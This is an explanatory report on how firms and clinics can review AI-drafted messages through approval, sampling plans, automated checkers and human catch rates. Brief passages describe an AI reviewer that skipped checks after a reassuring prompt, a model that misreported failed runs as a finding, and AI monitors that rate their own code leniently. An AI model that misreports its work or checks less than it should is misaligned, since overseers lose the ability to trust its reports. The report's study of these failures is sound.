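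ICFDT (2026), a body that issues credentials to derivatives professionals and declares its interest in the matter, addresses the second risk factor, the preparer's qualifications. It argues that authorship of AI-written text is spread across a model, a prompt, a template and a validation step, so the only person with qualifications to assess is whoever signed off. It wants FINRA to say so and to have firms record that person's name. Under sampling, nobody signs off on most individual messages, so firms would presumably have to record the name of the person who validated the system.

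Comments closed on 11 September 2026, and FINRA does not appear to have taken the proposal further since. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve any change to the rule, so for now principals must still approve retail communications in advance. In October, the SEC approved a separate amendment to Rule 2210. According to *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026), it allows firms to show projected returns to investors who can evaluate them. The history of that amendment suggests how long brokers may wait for this one. FINRA first raised the idea in 2017, and the SEC put an earlier version on hold in 2024. FINRA's board approved the amendments in June 2025 (FINRA, 2025), and the SEC approved them 16 months later.

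### How many messages to read

Arithmetic can answer some of what Collins asks. Suppose for now that a reviewer spots every fault in the messages she reads, though no real reviewer does.

If a share p of messages is faulty and she reads n of them, chosen at random, the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n. The chance that she sees at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of messages are faulty, a reviewer who samples 100 has only a 63% chance of seeing a fault. To reach 95%, she needs to sample 299, because the chance that none of them is faulty is 0.99^299, or just under 0.05.

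| Fault rate | Messages needed for a 95% chance of seeing a fault |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula does not include the total number of messages. As long as the sample is a small share of that total, a sample of 299 works as well for a bank that sends a million messages a month as for a shop that sends 10,000. Reading the sample at half a minute per message takes about two and a half hours.

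By the rule of three, if a random sample of n messages contains no faults, the company can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded, because a 5% chance is one in 20. After 300 messages without a fault, the company can be confident that the rate is below about 1%. After 30, it can be confident only that the rate is below about 10%, so a manager who has read 30 good replies has little evidence that the system works.

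Reviewers can spot a fault more easily than they can measure how common faults are. If they read 500 messages and find ten faulty, the best estimate of the fault rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. To estimate a 2% rate to within half a percentage point either way, they would have to read about 3,000 messages, which would take 25 hours. A small company may therefore be able to tell only that its fault rate has not become terrible. A fall in the monthly figure from 2% to 1.4% would not be good evidence of improvement.

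Sampling is least effective at catching rare, serious errors. If one message in 10,000 discloses another customer's data, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including such a message. A reviewer would need to read about 30,000 messages for a 95% chance of seeing one, and by then customers would have had the messages for some time.

### Random and risk-weighted samples

In a random sample, every message has the same chance of selection, so the share of faulty messages in the sample is a fair estimate of the share among all messages. In a risk-weighted sample, reviewers read more of the messages that are more likely to be faulty or would do more harm if they were. FINRA's eight factors would be one way to set the weights.

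Suppose 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 monthly messages concern refunds and 11% of these are faulty, while only 1% of the other 9,000 are. That makes 110 faulty refund messages and 90 other faulty messages, or 2% overall. A random sample of 500 would contain about 50 refund messages and 450 others, and reviewers would find about ten faulty messages. If they read 300 refund messages and 200 others instead, they would find about 35.

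The second sample is much better for finding faults and repairing their causes. But 35 faults in 500 messages is 7%, and a manager who reported that as the shop's fault rate would overstate it more than threefold. To correct this, the manager can work out the rate in each group and weight it by the group's share of all messages: 11% × 0.1 + 1% × 0.9 = 2%. This estimate is no more precise than the random sample's, even though it rests on three times as many faults, because most of the shop's messages are in the group that reviewers sampled lightly.

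Risk weighting also depends on guessing the risks correctly. If reviewers read only refund messages, they will miss errors in delivery messages, so it makes sense to review a modest random sample of all messages as well. Random sampling also offers a reasonable answer to Collins's question about sorting. Software can sort messages by product, template and channel without a person reading each one, and reviewers can check whether the sorting works by reading a random sample of the messages classed as low-risk.

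Reviewers should sample each template separately. If a shop uses a template for one message in 1,000 and its wording is wrong, a random sample would need nearly 3,000 messages for a 95% chance of including the error. Reading one message from that template would be enough, because they all contain the error. A shop with 200 templates could read two messages from each every month, 400 in all, and find every repeated error in the fixed wording within a month. This method does not make it easier to find errors that occur in only one message.

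### Dodge's plan from the factory floor

The drawback of a fixed sample is that reviewers read the same number of messages in a good month as in a disastrous one. Factories had the same problem, and in 1943 the American statistician Harold Dodge published a plan, now called CSP-1, that adjusts the amount of checking to what the inspector finds. The US military later adopted the plan in a standard that was last revised in 1988, according to SQC Online's *Military Standard 1235C*.

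*A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), from Bell Labs, sets out the procedure for items coming off a production line one after another. Applied to drafts, it runs as follows:

1. Check every draft until i drafts in a row are sound.
2. From then on, check only a fraction f of the drafts, and send the rest unread.
3. At the first faulty draft, go back to checking every one.

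Take i = 100, f = 5% and a fault rate p of 2%, and suppose that somebody corrects each faulty draft the reviewer finds before it goes out. The chance that any particular 100 drafts are all sound is only 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the reviewer will usually have to start her count again several times. On average she reads

(1 − 0.98^100) ÷ (0.02 × 0.98^100) ≈ 327 drafts

before she can switch to sampling. Then she reads one draft in 20, and since one in 50 is faulty, about 1,000 drafts go by before she finds a fault and has to return to full checking. She reads 50 of those 1,000. In a full cycle of 1,327 drafts she has therefore read 377:

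share checked = 377 ÷ 1,327 ≈ 28%

escape rate = 2% × (1 − 28%) ≈ 1.4%

In a month of 10,000 drafts, 200 of them faulty, the reviewer reads 2,800 and stops about 57 of the faulty ones. She misses about 143 because she never reads them. Continuous sampling is no better than checking a fixed 28% of drafts at random while the fault rate stays at 2%, but it has an advantage when the rate changes.

| Fault rate | Share of drafts checked | Escape rate |
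|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 8% | 0.46% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.87% |
| 2% | 28% | 1.43% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.50% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.51% |

As drafts get worse, the reviewer spends more of her time on full checking, and past a certain point fewer faults escape. With these settings, the long-run escape rate never exceeds about 1.5%, whatever the fault rate. Statisticians call this ceiling the average outgoing quality limit. Unlike with a flat sample, a company can choose the ceiling in advance without knowing how good its AI system is.

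Different pairs of i and f give nearly the same ceiling. With i = 72 and f = 10%, the ceiling is again about 1.5%, but at a fault rate of 0.5% the reviewer reads 14% of drafts instead of 8%. In return, she notices trouble sooner. *GERT Analysis of Dodge's CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan* (Shankar and Mohapatra, 1994) provides tables for finding the pair that meets a given ceiling with the least checking when the usual fault rate is known.

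### Where the plan fits AI messages badly

Dodge's ceiling assumes that the production process is "in control". Derman, Johns and Lieberman's *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* defines this as every item having the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. A model that occasionally invents a delivery date may come close to meeting this condition, but a template with the wrong deadline doesn't, because every letter made from it has the same error.

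Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the procedure still guarantees a ceiling on the escape rate without this assumption, but the ceiling can be far higher. In the worst pattern, the system makes no errors while the reviewer checks every draft, then makes an error in every draft as soon as she starts sampling. With f = 5%, an average of 19 faulty drafts go out before she picks one to check. She then checks 100 sound drafts, and the pattern repeats. On average, 19 of every 120 messages go out with errors, an escape rate of about 16% instead of 1.5%.

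No real system is likely to behave so perversely for long, but the figure of 19 applies much more widely. Each faulty draft has a one in 20 chance of selection, so whenever a new error appears during sampling, an average of 19 customers receive it before the reviewer first sees it. The average is the same whether the error affects every draft or one in 50, though at one in 50 the reviewer takes longer to find it. If a company could not accept 19 wrong letters of a given kind, 5% is too small a sample for that kind of letter.

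The formulas also need a fairly long run of items to be accurate. In simulations of production runs of 200 to 15,000 items, Mayureesawan found that they were very good approximations for runs of at least 2,000. A clinic that sends 300 messages a month would need more than half a year to send 2,000, and by then its supplier may well have changed the model.

CSP-1 stops a faulty draft only if the draft waits for the reviewer. That works for email but badly for live chat, where customers will not wait through a sudden return to full checking. If reviewers read messages after they are sent, the company learns more about the problem by returning to full checking but does not protect the customers who received those messages, and the escape rates in the table no longer apply. Staffing is also difficult, because a reviewer who has 800 drafts to read in a good month could have 9,000 in a bad one.

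In one respect, though, the factory calculation understates the value of sampling. The inspector in CSP-1 removes the faulty item and carries on, but a reviewer who finds a wrong deadline in a refund letter can have the template corrected the same afternoon, and the shop can write to everyone who received it. One catch may then prevent thousands of later errors, a benefit the 1.4% does not include. The shop would do well to keep a separate count for each important template, so that a fault in one does not send reviewers back to reading all the others.

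### Approval first, then sampling

A company or clinic can also combine approval and sampling in a fixed order. Suppose a clinic lets an AI system issue acne prescriptions, but only from a short list of skin creams. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

The same arithmetic applies to prescriptions, although they are decisions rather than customer messages. If the physician finds nothing wrong with the first 100, the rule of three puts the fault rate below about 3%. But a system that made a mistake with one patient in 100 would still have a 37% chance of getting through the first stage without a fault. If all 500 are sound, the limit falls to about 0.6%. The middle stage therefore supplies most of the evidence, but any mistake is found only after the patient has the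 prescription. That delay is easier to accept because the list of treatments is short and a wrong choice among skin creams can do only limited harm.

Under Dodge's plan, one faulty prescription in the first stage would restart the count. If 1% of prescriptions were faulty, the physician would have to review an average of 173 to reach 100 sound ones in a row. If the threshold depended only on the number of patients, the same system would pass after 100, regardless of its mistakes, unless somebody decided to hold it back.

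The last stage has to deal with later changes. Suppose the physician reads 20 prescriptions a week. If an update made one prescription in ten faulty, the physician would have an 88% chance of seeing a fault in the first week. If it made one in 100 faulty, reaching a 95% chance would take 15 weeks. Returning to advance approval for the first 100 patients after each update would add little work by comparison, and would keep any fault the physician recognised from reaching a patient.

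## The case for automated checks on every message

Sampling leaves most messages unread, so it usually misses rare, serious errors. An automated check can examine every draft before it goes out. It applies the same tests to the thousandth draft as to the first and is fast enough for live chat. People can then spend their time on cases that need judgement, such as a complaint that the policy does not cover.

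Automated checking is also cheap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI checkers on 5,003 judgements of how well a text, such as an essay or a chatbot's reply, met a given criterion. Jev, one of the two cheapest, gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. It made all the judgements in 29 seconds for about six cents. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 325 times as much. If customer messages cost about the same to judge, checking four claims in each of 10,000 messages would cost about 50 cents with Jev and about $165 with Gemini. A person would need about 83 hours to do the reading.

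### From claims to a decision

Suppose the shop's draft to the customer with the cracked kettle reads: "We have refunded $40 to your card. The money will arrive within five working days, and you may keep the kettle." A check could handle it like this:

1. Split the draft into separate claims: the refund, the amount, the arrival time and the permission to keep the kettle.
2. Find the evidence for each one, in the payment log, the order record or the current policy.
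3. Compare the claim with the evidence. An ordinary software rule can tell whether the log shows $40 going to this customer. The policy on damaged goods is prose, so a language model has to judge whether it supports the promise. It should be able to answer "cannot tell" as well as yes or no.
4. Score the risk, from the chance that a claim is wrong and the harm it would do, and then send the draft, block it or refer it to a person.

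If a draft mentions a refund that the log doesn't show, the system should block the draft until someone issues the refund or the model rewrites the sentence. If the policy doesn't cover whether customers keep broken kettles, a person should decide. An automated check with access to the log of the AI system's steps could also find a refund issued without an eligibility check.

The result depends heavily on the second step. A check that uses an outdated returns policy will approve the old deadline every time. Checking claims also doesn't catch omissions, because a reply that ignores the customer's question may contain no false claims. The check needs a separate test for whether the reply answers the question.

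Judging prose is harder for automated checks than matching amounts. The main checkers in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison agreed with human judgements only 70 to 80% of the time when applying yes-or-no criteria to chatbot replies to health questions.

### Stanford's check on drafts to patients

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* describes a check that Stanford researchers built for the AI drafts clinicians there receive. They began with a list of possible errors. Physicians and researchers wrote the first version, a language model applied it to 1,000 past exchanges and proposed additions, and a physician revised the result. The final list has 59 kinds of error, from including another patient's data to omitting advice on when to seek urgent help.

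The check has two stages. A language model first uses the patient's message and details from the medical record to check whether the draft contains any error, and explains its verdict. If it finds one, it classifies the error using the list. In an enhanced version, the model is also given up to five similar messages from the archive, with the replies clinicians wrote. These show how the clinic normally handles such a request, information a general model otherwise lacks.

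The team ran both versions on 1,570 drafts, and one physician independently reviewed 100 of them.

| | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drafts flagged, of 1,570 | 350 | 307 |
| Exact agreement with the physician on a draft | 33% | 50% |
| Share of the physician's errors that the check also found | 29% | 58% |
| Share of the check's errors that the physician also found | 23% | 44% |

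Giving the check past replies roughly doubled the share of errors it found and reduced false alarms, even though catching more errors usually means raising more false alarms. A shop with an archive of good replies could try this.

The absolute results are less encouraging. The physician found at least one error in 57 of the 100 drafts, while the enhanced check flagged only 36. Even if all 36 flags were right, 21 of the 64 drafts it passed had an error, about a third. The team deliberately included more flagged drafts than a random sample would have, so the check may well catch a smaller share of the drafts with errors in ordinary use. The 50% agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because it includes drafts in which neither the physician nor the check found an error, possibly as many as 43.

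Many of the missed errors broke the clinic's own working rules, some of which nobody had written down. The check was also too strict about wording, finding communication problems in 32 drafts while the physician found them in 16. Some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste, since the study had no second physician to show how far two experts would agree. But unwritten rules limit automated checks at any company. If support staff know that a certain supplier always delivers late but nobody has written this down, the check cannot use that knowledge to assess a promised date.

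One result favours the automated check, which found missed escalations and missing safety advice slightly more often in the drafts that clinicians used than in those they did not use. An automated check can look for these omissions in every draft.

### An AI reviewer that stopped looking

An AI checker does not get tired, but it can still check too little. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this with short financial briefs, each giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies from their latest quarterly filings. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the drafts, Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed them. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking all nine figures took nine lookups.

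In Lijo's prompt, each lookup counted as three minutes of work and each error that reached the client counted as ten hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes, and was worth making if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty.

In the main comparison, Sonnet reviewed the same 40 draft briefs under different instructions. The true error rate was 30%. When the prompt gave that rate, no wrong figures got through. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, Sonnet made 7.2 fewer lookups on average and made none in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine briefs (22.5%) went out with a wrong figure.

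Skipping the check was the right decision given the information in the prompt. At the stated error rate of 3%, a full check takes 27 minutes and saves an expected 18. The reviewer calculated correctly, but the error rate was false, so the fault lay with the prompt. A manager could cause the same failure by writing "our drafts are 97% accurate" in a checker's instructions, perhaps based on a supplier's brochure.

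Warning the reviewing model did little good. When Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, 17.5% of briefs still had a wrong figure. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% claim was unverified but looked nothing up. Yet across all the versions, it corrected the error each of the 20 times it looked up a line that showed a figure was wrong.

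It would be safer to leave the drafter's record out of the prompt and have ordinary software compare every figure, so that the amount of checking doesn't depend on the model. Checking only a few claims to save money is a poor compromise. When Lijo capped the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

Lijo tested only one reviewer model, with planted errors and with costs stated in its instructions. Other models may respond differently, and few customer-service prompts state the cost of a mistake. The experiment shows that a reassuring number can stop an AI reviewer from checking, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real systems.

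### Why a drafter and a checker can share a blind spot

Suppose the shop's policy allows returns "within 30 days" but doesn't specify the starting date. The shop counts from the order date, but the drafting model counts from delivery. A checker that uses the same model will probably make the same mistake and approve the draft. A different model might too, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

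Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this overlap on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer, and greater still between more accurate models, even from different developers. When one model graded another, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer itself.

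These figures suggest that using another developer's model as the checker, as is commonly advised, helps only a little. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers about two to seven percentage points more often than two models from different developers.

Adding a second AI checker has the same problem. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when Jev was confidently wrong, 96% of the verdicts from three language models repeated its answer, compared with about half if the errors had been unrelated. Passing Jev's doubtful cases to one of those models saved money but never raised accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points over the best single checker, even when the cut-off for doubtful cases was chosen in hindsight. If two checkers each miss 30% of faulty drafts, 9% of faulty drafts get past both when the misses are unrelated, but 27%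 get past when the second checker repeats nine in ten of the first one's misses.

Many of those judgements were ratings of essays and conversations, and the AI checkers' ratings were mostly harsher than the human raters'. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore reflect a stricter shared standard rather than mistakes. Standards are less likely to differ on a refund amount, and a rule that compares $40 with the payment log does not depend on a language model reading the message correctly. Rules and independent records probably protect customers better than a third or fourth model would.

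Models may also judge their own work too leniently. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on everyday tasks from their own research group, Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then wrongly reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

Epoch's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, are far more open-ended than checking a refund. More direct evidence comes from code, which is either correct or not. *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves* scored models on a scale where 1 means always rating correct code above faulty code and 0.5 is guessing. One model scored 0.99 on code from elsewhere and 0.89 on code it had just written. A company that tests its checker only on old drafts could miss this drop.

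More capable models may not solve the problem of self-preference, the tendency to favour their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse. Self-preference is hard to measure, though, because a strong model that prefers its own answer may be right.

### The work left for people

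Someone has to decide how suspicious the check should be. Suppose 200 of the shop's 10,000 monthly drafts are faulty, and the shop is choosing between two settings (the figures are invented):

| Setting | Faulty drafts flagged | Sound drafts flagged | Drafts for a person to read |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lenient | 120 | 98 | 218 |
| Strict | 160 | 490 | 650 |

The strict setting flags 40 more faulty drafts but gives people 432 more to read. At three minutes each, that is nearly 22 hours, or about half an hour for each extra faulty draft caught. The extra time may be justified for messages about refunds but not for delivery updates, so the shop should choose a setting for each kind of message. The choice depends on how much an error would harm the customer, which the software's supplier cannot judge.

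People also need to audit the drafts that the check passed, because the flagged drafts can reveal its false alarms but not its misses. At the strict setting, the check passes 9,350 drafts, 40 of them faulty, so an auditor would have to read about 700 at random for a 95% chance of finding even one faulty draft. The auditors should be people working from the original records, because a second AI model may miss the same faults. A change to either the drafting model or the checking model calls for a new audit, because the old result was for a different pair of models.

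An audit may also show that a check is unnecessary. Haiku made no errors of its own in the 140 briefs that Lijo examined, so its error rate is below about 2.1% with 95% confidence, if the briefs are independent. At the prices in Lijo's prompt, a full check was not worth its cost. But Lijo knew this only because all 140 briefs had been audited against the filings.

Finally, whoever handles the referrals needs to see the disputed claim, the record it conflicts with and the check's reason for flagging it. The reviewer should verify that reason, because in Stanford's test the physician disagreed with more than half of the errors that even the better version reported. The reviewer also needs the authority to settle the matter and a way to change the policy afterwards. If three customers a week ask whether they can keep a cracked kettle, the shop should write down the answer so that the check can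 use it next time.

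## How many errors reviewers catch in AI-written text

Approving drafts, reading samples and handling the exceptions from an automated check all depend on reviewers recognising errors. Researchers can measure how often they do by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers remove. The experiment closest to customer service used doctors and messages from patients.

### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

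Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area to answer 18 patient messages in a simulation. Each message came with an AI draft, which the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

- a misspelt drug name;
- outdated advice on Covid vaccination;
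- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a PcMED Project summary for clinicians, reports that the average doctor missed about two thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. One doctor corrected all four drafts, and only five noticed the problem with the reply about a child.

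Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed the error, so at least 20% edited the draft but left the error in. As in the clinic pilots, the amount of editing doesn't reliably indicate how many errors reviewers catch.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had just sent at least one message containing an error.

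These figures are rough. Twenty doctors each had four errors to catch, and even if those 80 chances were independent, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 44%. Four errors are also too few to represent everything that can go wrong in a reply. The doctors may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was waiting for an answer. On the other hand, more than one draft in five was faulty, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the same doctors might do worse with a more reliable system.

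The most important limitation is that no group of doctors answered the same messages without AI drafts, so it is unknown how many of these mistakes doctors would have made on their own.

The 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, mentioned earlier, compared replies doctors wrote themselves with AI drafts they edited, but did not measure what share of errors they caught. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, six radiation oncologists first answered invented messages from cancer patients themselves, then edited GPT-4's answers. The edited replies were closer in length and content to the AI drafts than to the replies the doctors had written themselves.

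The doctors often kept the educational passages, presumably because they found them useful, and patients may well be better off with them. But if the draft largely determines what the reply covers, anything missing from the draft is likely to be missing from the reply too. Drafts in this experiment were dangerous most often because they failed to tell the patient to seek care immediately.

### Following a wrong answer

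In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) made the comparison that Biro and colleagues could not, but with puzzles instead of messages. They used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

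In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT in a window beside the question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer a random selection of questions correctly and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to the rest. People without AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access to ChatGPT scored 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong.

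Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of what it told them was false.

In one further experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate overall, but they followed wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). In another, people who were paid for correct answers and told after each question whether they had got it right rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback.

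The participants were solving puzzles with optional AI help, and nobody had asked them to review anything. A support agent receives a draft whether she wants one or not, and checking it is her job, so she may be more suspicious. But the puzzle answers were easier to check than most customer messages, because participants could test them with simple arithmetic and did not have to look up an order.

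In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave 373 consultants at Boston Consulting Group a task much like their usual work. The consultants received a spreadsheet of a company's finances and notes from interviews with company insiders, and were asked which brand had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4, given the same files and instructions, would reach the wrong conclusion.

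Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 without training and 60% of those who used it after a short training in writing prompts. The consultants with AI were faster, taking about 31 minutes, or 26 with the training, compared with 38 for those without AI. The training, which taught people to use the model better rather than to check its output, seems to have lowered accuracy, although the difference between the two AI groups is only marginally significant.

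Graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation for how coherent and persuasive it was. Consultants who used AI scored higher, even among those who had recommended the wrong brand. A reviewer who sees only the finished text may therefore be less likely to object to a wrong answer when AI helped write it.

This experiment used a model from April 2023, and a current one might well read the interview notes correctly. But the experiment tested what people do when the AI is wrong in a way they don't expect, which can happen with any model that still makes mistakes.

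### What a low catch rate shows

For the experiments with a comparison group, the table gives the percentage of answers that were wrong when people had no AI and when they had an AI that was wrong or handled the task badly. Subtracting the first percentage from the second gives the difference in error rate.

| Task | Without AI | With faulty AI | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Puzzles | 54.2% | 68.5% | 14.3 points |
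| Puzzles, with payment and feedback | 35.8% | 54.5% | 18.7 points |
| Consulting case, GPT-4 | 15.5% | 29.4% | 13.9 points |
| Consulting case, GPT-4 and training | 15.5% | 40.0% | 24.5 points |

Most of the wrong answers to the puzzles would probably have happened anyway. For every 69 wrong answers people gave with faulty AI, people working alone gave 54, because the puzzles are hard and the wrong answer is tempting even without a chatbot. The consulting case was easier than the puzzles for people working alone, and the AI accounts for roughly half of the mistakes on it in one group and three fifths in the other.

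The second row also makes the effect of payment and feedback look less impressive. People rejected wrong AI answers twice as often, but they also did much better without AI, and the gap between the two did not shrink. They seem to have tried harder at everything rather than become especially good at resisting the AI. The unaided figure in that row comes from one puzzle per person, so the gap's increase from 14.3 to 18.7 points means little.

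The same subtraction can't be done for Biro's doctors, and the result might differ for each error. A doctor writing her own reply would seldom misspell a drug she prescribes every week, but she could easily give outdated vaccination advice from memory.

Whether this gap matters depends on what the clinic is deciding. If it wants to know whether a doctor's approval makes AI drafts safe, the catch rate is the right figure. If doctors miss two thirds of faulty drafts, those drafts reach patients, whatever the reason. If the clinic is choosing between reviewed AI drafts and replies that doctors write themselves, a low catch rate isn't enough to decide, because the clinic also needs to know how many errors doctors would make alone.

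A low catch rate also does not prove that reviewers trust the AI too much. Lijo points out that the consultants may have overestimated GPT-4, or they may have reasonably judged that an experiment did not justify more checking. The published data fit both explanations. The consultants did have some reason to care, since Boston Consulting Group reported the best fifth to their supervisors and a good result could affect their bonuses.

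Trust in AI and the effort of making corrections both seem to affect how many errors people catch. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who said they trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if they had a favourable attitude towards AI or if the correction took extra work. The finding about extra work may be more useful to a company, because it is easier to reduce the work a correction takes than to change what people think of AI.

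Finally, every catch rate depends on what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 clinical notes from three commercial AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write it up. Two AI models tried to refute each suspected error. By the main standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one real failure, but the figure ranged from 28% to 97% across the standards the team tried on a sample of the notes. A reviewer who fixed the same ten problems would have a very different catch rate at each end of that range.

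Planted errors avoid the dispute because the experimenter knows where they are. But the experimenter also chooses which errors to plant, and that choice can affect the catch rate. A company that plants wrong customer names will probably measure a higher catch rate than one that plants slightly wrong return deadlines, even with the same reviewers.

### Checking text that people wrote

People miss errors in one another's writing too. FINRA's staff found problems in about one in ten of the brokers' communications that a qualified principal had already approved. Peer reviewers also miss errors in research papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 60 randomly chosen published papers about AI. Researchers then examined every mistake it reported by hand and confirmed 263, or more than four per paper, including 86 that they judged more substantive. The real number is probably higher,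 because the checker found only 60% of the errors that the researchers planted in a separate test.

The papers' authors and reviewers had missed all of those mistakes, so it is hard to blame AI authorship for every error that a reviewer misses. But nobody knows how many other mistakes the reviewers caught before publication, so we can't calculate a catch rate from the study to compare with Biro's one third.

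A fairer comparison would give the same people both kinds of text without telling them which is which. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and O'Donnell, 2025) reports such a comparison at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. A hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the patient's stay. For each of 100 admissions, the team had one version by a physician and one by an AI model. Ten resident doctors edited them, with ten minutes to review the patient's record and then three minutes to edit the pair.

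The residents changed 44.8% of the physicians' text and 31.5% of the AI's. Senior doctors then found the edited AI summaries at least as complete, concise and cohesive as the edited physician summaries, but with more invented statements. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* presents this as a sign that polished AI text leads doctors to overlook mistakes.

The residents may have caught a smaller share of the AI's errors, but the AI's summaries may also have contained more errors to begin with. Suppose the AI's summaries started with 20 invented statements and the physicians' with ten, and the residents removed half of each. Ten would remain in the AI's summaries and five in the physicians', even though the catch rate was the same. To rule this out, someone would have to count the invented statements before editing as well as after. The residents did not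 know who had written each summary, so it is unlikely that they were deferring to AI as such. If they did catch a smaller share of the AI's errors, the cause was probably in the text.

A randomised trial with scientific abstracts is consistent with this. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) paid people with relevant expertise to edit an abstract, written by either a person or an AI, until it was good enough for an imaginary conference. Only some editors were told which they had. Those who were not told made fewer changes to the AI-written abstracts, often because they found them more readable.

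The difference disappeared when editors knew the source. They changed the human text less once they knew that a person had written it, while the "AI" label had little effect on how much they changed the AI's text. Editing an abstract is mostly a matter of style, so the trial provides little evidence about factual errors. Still, a company that expects reviewers to read drafts more critically when they are labeled as AI-written should probably test whether they do.

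Reviewers have good reason to change less of an AI-written text if it contains no more errors than a colleague's and reads better. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records and found 11 inaccuracies in those written by AI and 12 in those written by other clinicians.

People therefore seem to edit fluent AI text less, even when they do not know where it came from. It is less certain whether they also miss more errors in it, because none of these studies planted the same errors in human and AI versions of a text and compared how many errors people found. A company with a few hundred old replies from its support agents could run that experiment cheaply itself.

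### Reviews that caught most of the errors

Some results are much better than Biro's. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical records, reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of almost nine-tenths.

The review also suggests that this task may be easier because a transcript is supposed to match what somebody said, so there is a definite right answer. Turning the transcript into a clinical record means deciding what is relevant, how to organise it and what to leave out, with no original to compare it with. Reviewing customer messages involves both kinds of work. Checking that a refund is $40 is like checking a transcript if the reviewer has the payment log open, but judging whether the reply deals with the customer's actual complaint is more like writing the record.

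In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes with the help of AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This shows that reviewers can catch such errors, but with only one error and six reviewers, the true catch rate for errors like this could be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%.

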